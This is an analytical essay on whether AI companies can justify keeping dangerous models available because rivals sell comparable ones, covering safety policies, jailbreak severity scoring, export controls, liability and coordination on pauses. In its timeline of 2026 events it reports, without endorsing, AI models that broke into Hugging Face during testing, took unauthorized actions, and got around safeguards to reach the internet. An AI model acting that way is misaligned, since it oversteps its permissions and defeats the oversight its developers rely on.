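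This argument implies that holding back can do harm, which is a stronger claim than that a withdrawal achieves nothing. It is more convincing when applied to a long pause in development than to the withdrawal of one model. A company that withdraws a model from customers can still study it and train the next one, although it loses revenue and perhaps influence.

The change drew strong criticism. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive and argued that Anthropic could have included the condition from the start. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

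Unlike the clauses from 2025, version 3.4 applies explicitly to models already in service. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. Extra requirements apply if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but defends its decision to go ahead partly on the ground that rivals' models pose much of that risk anyway. The report must then:

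- compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of relevant competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected the decision;
- describe any benefits of "continuing to maintain our existing models" or of building more capable ones;
- list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need the agreement of the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the report. The policy does not require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival it cites. An outside review is required only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions.

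The schedule also works better for slow decisions than for urgent ones. If someone found a serious jailbreak the week after a Risk Report came out, Anthropic could keep the model running for months before it had to explain why in the next report.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Its policy defines these as models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress.

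If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it promises to wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a competitor has a comparable model and weak protections, which is the situation that matters most for the argument against withdrawal.

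Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because either expected progress or an existing model can meet the threshold. But Anthropic's promise to wait would still depend on clear evidence that no rival was close, which would be hard to get while several companies sell models of similar ability.

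On November 30, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did not say that a rival had to do the same. The policy allows such a pause, since Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even where the policy did not require it. A pause on new releases leaves existing models in service.

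### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has stricter conditions, but its clause, which Williams and colleagues quote in full, covers only lowering safeguards. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

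Rigorous confirmation would be difficult for a rival's closed model, since a developer may be unsure even about its own. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Outsiders also can't see much of what a rival does to prevent misuse, such as monitoring accounts, so they may underestimate its safeguards. If OpenAI applied its condition strictly, it could probably use the clause more often in response to open-weight models than to closed ones.

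*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of this framework on August 18. The company said that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached this level, which the company calls Critical, and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI based that judgment on Astra's own abilities. The clause on rivals affects which safeguards a model at that level needs, not whether the model has reached it.

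### Scoring a jailbreak

Rivals' models can also affect how urgently a developer responds to a jailbreak. When the June controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale with four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
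| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

The technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 would score low on capability gain, since Anthropic found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It would probably also score low on ease of weaponization, because the researchers needed several manual steps. A jailbreak that exposed everything Mythos 5 could do would score high on capability gain and breadth, even if it were hard to find.

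The first criterion is a sensible way to set priorities. Engineers who can fix only one jailbreak today should choose the one that gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. But the score measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools already available, not how much harm people could do with it. A jailbreak's score could drop from high in June to low in October because a comparable open-weight model had come out. The jailbroken model would be as dangerous as before, and attackers as a whole would be better equipped.

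The phrase "widely available" also needs a definition. A rival's closed model may be able to write the same exploit but refuse unless someone jailbreaks it as well. If testers run that model with its safeguards off, they will find a substitute that ordinary attackers don't have. This was less of a problem in Anthropic's June comparison because the company had said that other public models needed no bypass.

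Anthropic did not explain how to combine the four scores, or who would assign them if companies disagreed. It promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It did not say which score, if any, should lead a company to withdraw a model.

### Export controls

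The June directive was an export control. The idea that such controls are pointless if buyers can get the product elsewhere long predates the dispute over Fable 5, and US law has had a procedure for these cases, called a foreign availability determination, since the Cold War.

Under Part 768 of the US Export Administration Regulations, a company can ask the Commerce Department to lift a national security control by showing that a comparable product is available from outside the United States. The country the control targets must be able to get the product in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Whether the product is of comparable quality depends on factors such as function and performance, including the features that led the government to restrict it. Even if the company proves all this, the president can keep the control for national security reasons.

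This test would have excluded most of Anthropic's evidence. Of the eight models that Anthropic said could reproduce the exploit demonstration, only Kimi K2.7 came from a foreign developer. Excluding domestic models makes sense for a government, which could restrict OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's if it considered both dangerous. Anthropic cannot restrict OpenAI's models, so a company and a government have reason to use different baselines. An open-weight model from China would easily meet the requirement on quantity, because anyone can copy it.

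The procedure would not have helped Anthropic much in June. It is designed for products on the government's published control list, not for controls imposed by a letter to one company. It also takes months, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a more general version of the same principle. In it, Congress declared that controls imposed by the United States alone are generally less effective when a product is widely available from foreign sources. The Act also requires officials who identify emerging technologies for control to consider how far other countries have developed them and whether controls would limit their spread. Officials must consider these factors but may still restrict a technology that is available abroad. Commerce's power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which it cited in June, comes from the same part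 of the Act.

The clearest rule on comparable models was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which never took full effect. It would have required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so more closed models would have become exempt as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule.

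The exemption avoided restricting a company's product when foreigners could download something better for free. Under such a rule, the release of GLM-5.3 would have exempted weaker closed models but probably not Mythos 5, which did much better on the harder hacking tests. However, the rule was meant to control the export of weights. A foreign buyer with a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. A customer who uses the model through its developer's servers cannot, so withdrawing that service can have quite different effects from blocking an export of the same model's weights.

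### European and Californian law

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not mention competing models, but a provider could argue that a withdrawal is not appropriate if everyone would move to an equally dangerous alternative.

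The Act's definitions make that argument harder. Its strictest obligations for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company that proves its model matches its rivals' best therefore gives the Commission a reason to apply those obligations.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. A developer that has signed its safety chapter can skip certain steps, including independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has, which in practice it will usually know only for its own models and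 open-weight ones.

These conditions reverse the logic of the argument against withdrawal, because they let a developer save work by showing that its model resembles one already found safe, but not one known to be dangerous.

The code is more lenient about securing model weights against theft. Its sixth commitment does not apply to a model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. Williams and colleagues read the code as permitting this comparison with open models, but found it less clear whether a developer could use a competitor's model to justify weaker protection against misuse.

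California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not create a power to withdraw models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore disregard a danger because a textbook or website gives the same instructions, but not because a rival's chatbot does. This rule is close to what Alaga and Chen call a pre-AI baseline.

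### The least careful company sets the standard

Williams and colleagues worry most that comparisons with competitors could start a race to the bottom. If every company may match its weakest rival, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. They give the example of Meta, which also weighs a model's benefits when it decides how to release it, and so may release one with fewer protections than its competitors would. Those competitors could then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken their own protections.

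Safeguards use enough computing power to make dropping them tempting. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need. A rival without such monitoring can serve more customers or train more models with the same chips.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival only weakly limits the race. Suppose four companies block 99%, 98%, 97% and 60% of harmful requests. If each of the first three only has to do better than the worst company, they could all drop to 61%, and the worst company would effectively have set the industry's standard. That drop would help the many attackers who don't know about the worst company's model or can't be bothered to switch to it, so OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, should prevent it if the company applies the condition honestly.

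Some older industries instead use comparisons to keep safety standards high. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. They found a closer parallel to AI in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But governments strictly oversee those laboratories, so a careless one can't set the standard for the others.

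Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is "very real", and that staying ahead to influence others also speeds up the whole field.

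This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see and that cost little to copy. It seems less likely to work for a withdrawal, which immediately loses a company customers. Anthropic's policy has a similar limit, in that the company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections when it could do so at comparable or lower cost, but does not promise to delay a model until it has matched them.

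Amodei and Anthropic also favor government action. Anthropic's policy describes third-party oversight of all relevant developers as probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice. Amodei proposes US legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI develops. If such rules applied to every developer, a company could no longer justify weak safeguards by pointing to a less careful competitor. The rules would not cover open-weight copies that people had already downloaded.

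### Small increases add up

Standards can also slip without anyone behaving recklessly. Suppose a company lowers its safeguards because this raises the total risk by only 5%, and nine others then do the same in turn. Each increase looked acceptable, but together they raise the total risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Williams and colleagues compare this to the story of a frog that does not notice its water heating up, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep".

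The same reasoning can stop companies from restoring their safeguards. Any one of them could lower the total risk by just under 5% by doing so, which may not seem worthwhile. If all ten did, the risk would fall by about 39%.

A fixed baseline makes the accumulation visible. Anthropic uses one in the part of its policy that covers help with new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold there depends on whether a model could replace rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore can't make an Anthropic model look less dangerous on this test. The company can still consider the competitor later, when it decides whether to keep the model in service despite the danger.

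Anthropic also promises to acknowledge publicly when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. This would let outsiders see total risk rising from one report to the next, but the policy does not set a level at which Anthropic would have to stop regardless of what others do.

### Liability when another model would have served

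A company that keeps a dangerous model in service may have to defend that choice in court. Courts usually decide whether a defendant caused an injury by asking whether it would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If the attacker could have done the same damage with another model, the company can argue, as opponents of withdrawal do, that the injury would have happened anyway.

Courts have long made exceptions where this test would excuse everyone. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who started a fire could avoid blame by pointing to the other fire, so many American courts hold both people responsible.

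Williams and colleagues apply the idea to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working there. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five operators liable for failing to protect the worker.

Liability in real asbestos cases has depended heavily on the court. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibers had caused the cancer. Britain's highest court allowed the workers' claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the same court limited each employer's liability to its own share of the damages, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months.

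Virginia's Supreme Court took a narrower approach in *Ford Motor Co. v. Boomer* (2013), a case about asbestos in car brakes. The claimant had to show that exposure to the brakes would have been enough to cause the cancer, but not that avoiding them would have prevented it. Under that rule, the worker in the five-mine example might lose, because no single mine was enough.

AI cases would often differ from all of these. The worker inhaled fibers at every mine, but an attacker who used model A may never have opened model B. The unused model contributed nothing, and courts don't usually excuse someone who caused harm because another person was ready to cause it. The availability of a rival's model could therefore count for less in court than in a company's own risk assessment. The asbestos cases are more relevant when several models contribute to one injury, as when people use different image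 generators to make sexual pictures of the same woman. In either situation, the victim would face other obstacles, such as the argument that the criminal is to blame, not the company whose product he used.

A victim who sues could use the company's own documents as evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that recognizes a risk, introduces safeguards and later weakens them to match a competitor can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The same would apply to a developer that published a report calling its model dangerous and kept selling it because others sold something similar. Anthropic's policy requires that kind of frankness, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives any company a reason to be less frank.

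## Whether a withdrawal changes what others do

Premise 4 of the argument against withdrawal is that nobody else changes what they do because of it. If this premise is false, withdrawing a model could be worthwhile even when every attacker switches to an equally useful one, because the withdrawal might lead other developers or governments to act.

### Four equal models

Suppose four companies each offer an equally capable model. Attackers switch freely between them and succeed 20 times a month as long as at least one model is available. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use the other three and still succeed 20 times a month. Withdrawing any one model while the others remain therefore prevents no successful attacks, although withdrawing all four would prevent 20 a month.

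The Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, divides the credit for a joint result. It gives each company the average difference its withdrawal makes over every order in which the four could withdraw. A company makes a difference of 20 successes a month if it withdraws last and none otherwise. Each company is last in a quarter of the orders, so its share is 20/4 = 5 successes a month.

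This share does not mean that a company averts five successes by withdrawing alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), explains why such shares are a bad guide to action. In his example, four people standing on a platform can lift 100 trapped miners to safety. You could be one of the four and claim a quarter of the credit, or 25 lives. Alternatively, you could save ten other people by yourself while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. Your share is larger if you stand on the platform, but if you save the ten, 110 people live instead of 100. Similarly, a company that could avert two attacks a month by paying for better defenses should prefer that to withdrawing one of four equal models, unless its withdrawal would influence the other companies.

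Parfit also argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Neither made the outcome worse, given what the other did, but both acted wrongly. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the example of the four models, that group is all four companies.

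This argument gives each company a reason to join a general withdrawal, but less reason to go first. Parfit's proposed rule for groups that could help people by acting together applies only if each member believes that enough of the other members will take part.

The value of going first therefore depends on how much it raises the chance that the rest will follow. If each of the three rivals has a 50% chance of following, independently of the others, all three follow 12.5% of the time, so the first withdrawal prevents an average of 2.5 successes a month (12.5% of 20). If each has an 80% chance, the average is about 10. All three are more likely to follow if their decisions are linked, which they probably are, because rivals watch one another. But if one of the four models is open-weight, the chance is zero, because nobody can withdraw the copies.

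### How one company might influence others

Outsiders find it hard to check a developer's warning about its own model. A withdrawal is more believable because a company would be unlikely to give up the money the model earns if it thought the model was safe. But it is weak evidence if the company benefits in other ways. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes distrust of the industry, including safety advocates from inside it, as the main barrier to oversight.

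*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeals for a slowdown would look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

A believable signal can also reveal to attackers what a model can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on August 7 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, its unreleased model. OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent with the public and security specialists, but attackers can read such announcements too. They couldn't use Astra at the time, but if a similar announcement concerned a withdrawn model, they would learn what to try with the comparable models still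 on sale.

A company can promise to stop if its rivals do, rather than stopping first. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's report also said that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less. A conditional promise protects a company from losing customers to rivals that carry on, but it achieves nothing if every company waits for another to stop first. It also requires a way to check that the others have stopped, which Anthropic said still had to be built.

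In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories accepted that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

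Acting alone can weaken a later agreement. In 1991 the economist Michael Hoel used a mathematical model of countries negotiating over pollution to show that if one country cuts its emissions before the talks, total emissions under the resulting agreement can be higher than if it had waited. This is because the early cut changes what each side stands to gain from a deal.

Competition law is another obstacle to mutual promises. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. The suit gives companies a reason to avoid explicit agreements even if it fails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need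 government support.

A company can also set a standard for regulators to adopt. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and called on governments to require this of other leading developers. He later wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, had called for similar steps across the industry. The government may have taken the idea from Anthropic, though the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Admitting evaluators also costs a company much less than withdrawing a product.

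Being open about a model's capabilities can also hurt its developer. Anthropic publicized what Mythos Preview could do, and in June an official said the government had singled out Anthropic because no other company's model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A developer that saw this might disclose less about its next model.

A withdrawal can also make the company's promises more believable. Suppose a company has said it will withdraw any model that crosses a certain line. If it makes an exception because rivals sell something similar, people will expect another exception next time, when the model may have no rivals and withdrawing it might prevent many attacks. But keeping the promise now may send users to a less careful company without preventing any attacks. The company could avoid this by promising to withdraw a model only when that would help, but it would usually be the one judging whether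 it would.

### Experiments on leading by example

In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), players could invest in something that paid the investor but harmed the whole group. When a leader went first and set a good example, the others invested 13% less in it than players without a leader.

That effect is modest, and it would matter even less with four equal models, because every reduction in investment in the game helped somewhat.

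The weak-link game is a closer parallel, because everyone's result depends on the least cooperative player. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013), groups of four played the game with one member choosing publicly before the rest. Leadership helped some groups, but most did poorly despite their leaders' efforts. AI companies might do even worse, because the last company selling a dangerous model could win its rivals' customers, whereas players in a weak-link game gain nothing by cooperating less than everyone else.

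A leader's example may influence others mainly when the leader knows something they don't. In the experiment reported in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007), one player contributed to a shared project before another. Going first raised total contributions when only the first player knew how valuable contributions were, but had no effect when both knew. This suggests that a withdrawal would influence rivals most if the developer had discovered a danger they had missed, and less if they had already tested their own comparable models and decided to keep them in service.

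Experiments have had mixed results on whether groups contribute more when leaders volunteer than when experimenters impose them. Rivas and Sutter (2011) found that they do, in *The Benefits of Voluntary Leadership in Experimental Public Goods Games*, but Cartwright and colleagues found no difference. The participants were playing for small sums in a laboratory, so their behavior is a rough guide to how companies would act with billions of dollars at stake.

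### Facial recognition in 2020

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large US technology companies announced limits on their facial recognition technology within four days. On June 8, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On June 10, Amazon suspended police use of its system, Rekognition, for a year. On June 11, Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to US police departments and would not do so until there was a national law.

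Police could still buy facial recognition from specialist companies such as Clearview AI, which lets them search for a face among billions of photographs collected from the web. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police.

All three companies faced the same protests, and civil-liberties groups had been pressing them for years, so the close timing of their announcements doesn't show that IBM persuaded the others. IBM may still have made silence more awkward for them. How much business a company would lose by stopping probably mattered too. Facial recognition was a small part of these three companies' business, while Clearview had little else to sell.

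The companies also failed to get the national law they wanted. Amazon said a year might give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules, but Congress passed none, and in 2021 Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely. Later in June 2020, Boston banned city officials from using facial recognition, but San Francisco had done so in 2019, before any of the three companies acted.

In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to work on a British government biometrics system that would include facial recognition for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which had covered only general-purpose software. Campaigners disagreed. The dispute shows that a loosely worded promise can lose much of its value as a signal.

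### The renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and announced that the United States would dispose of its stocks, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972. More than 180 countries have since joined.

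Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons probably helped bring about the treaty banning them, because the United States could then support a treaty without giving up anything more. But Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone before he acted, and the Soviet Union insisted until 1971 that chemical weapons be banned at the same time.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Leitenberg and Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Soviet officials believed the United States had kept its own secret program. If so, the United States gave up a whole class of weapons and still failed to convince its main rival that it had done so. The treaty provided for no inspections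 that could have reassured either side.

The United States also gave up relatively little. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use, and it didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. Many of the countries that joined the treaty had never wanted such weapons. A company that earns billions of dollars from an AI model would find it much harder to follow a rival in withdrawing it.

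### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or training in 2026:

| Date | Company | What it held back | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, except for selected organizations | The model's hacking ability |
| May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, except for vetted security teams | Looser limits on security work |
| June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, except for about 20 companies | A government request |
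| July–August | OpenAI | Some training and research | The breach of Hugging Face, and later Astra's abilities |
| July–August | Anthropic | Some tests and training | Unauthorized actions by its models |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model's unauthorized internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | A wish to raise its safety standards |

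None of these steps took away a model that customers were already using, so they are only indirect evidence about withdrawal. Delaying a product or a training run is usually less disruptive than removing a model people rely on. If rivals don't match these steps, they would be even less likely to match a withdrawal.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's April restriction only in part. According to Claw Times, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in two versions, a widely available one with standard safeguards and a more permissive one for vetted defenders. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to the public, although AISI judged its hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. On May 7 it began offering the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams. Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's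 approach (Machine Herald, 2026).

OpenAI therefore restricted the versions with looser safeguards but not its main model. Anthropic's example may have influenced this decision, but even without it, a company that builds a more permissive hacking tool has an obvious reason to check who gets it.

The training pauses look more like one company following another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach in July, the company immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays"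 to its research. But smaller-scale training and sales of its existing models continued.

Two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time of the announcement.

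Anthropic was the second company to announce a pause, but it had stopped the work after incidents involving its own models, which it disclosed in July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' letter for both pauses. The letter may have encouraged them, but each company was also dealing with its own security failures. Nolan suggests that the two were competing to appear attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Such competition could make a rival more willing to match a short pause but less willing to match a costly withdrawal.

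Rivals were quicker to endorse Amodei's call for slower development. On September 12, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, all publicly supported his essay within nine hours of its publication, according to Berkowitz. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, so the essay, or the public alarm surrounding it, seems to have changed what he was willing to say. The endorsements didn't commit any of them to a particular delay.

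OpenAI paused training again from September 20 to October 1, starting eight days after the endorsements (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the pause followed another security failure, in which an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. That failure would have given OpenAI good reason to pause even if Amodei had written nothing.

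Anthropic's decision in November is a better test because no incident prompted it. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the initial training of its next one by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits human values and intentions. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so it had new investors to answer to.

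Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz does not report a matching delay at OpenAI. But a few days is too short to judge the response, and a rival that follows in January may have its own reasons by then.

In August, Nick Moës, who runs the nonprofit The Future Society, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Three months later, Anthropic took the same risk of being replaced by a rival.

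### How the government came to restrict GPT-5.6

The clearest change after the June suspension came from the US government. Two weeks after ordering Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, and that the government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

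On June 26, OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6. It released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) note in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, unlike the binding order against Anthropic. But a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models offline, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

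The suspension may not have caused the request. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for voluntary government testing of models before release. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. This fits the reason officials had given for restricting only Anthropic two weeks earlier.

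On the other hand, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer. Some review of GPT-5.6 was probably coming anyway, and the dispute with Anthropic may have made it stricter. If so, the suspension changed how the government treated the next comparable model, and premise 4 was partly false.

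The government could also restrict competing developers at the same time, which no company could do alone. From June 26 to 30, it was restricting the most advanced models of two developers, so users who lost one could not freely switch to the other. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 remained available, so the restrictions could reduce only the attacks for which those models were not good enough.

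This influence came from the government's power to issue orders, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals would follow a voluntary withdrawal. The influence also depended on officials treating similar models alike. Roytburg and Nolan cite critics who called the approach improvised licensing, with no published criteria and no way to appeal. If companies can't tell which abilities will trigger a restriction, they may try to stay on good terms with officials instead of building safer models.

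Other countries may respond to a withdrawal by trying to depend less on the United States. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI, according to Sobhan. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such restrictions give countries a strong incentive to build advanced models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Building a leading model takes a lot of money and computing power, so these efforts would have little effect during an 18-day suspension. Over several years, they could add comparable models that the US government cannot withdraw.
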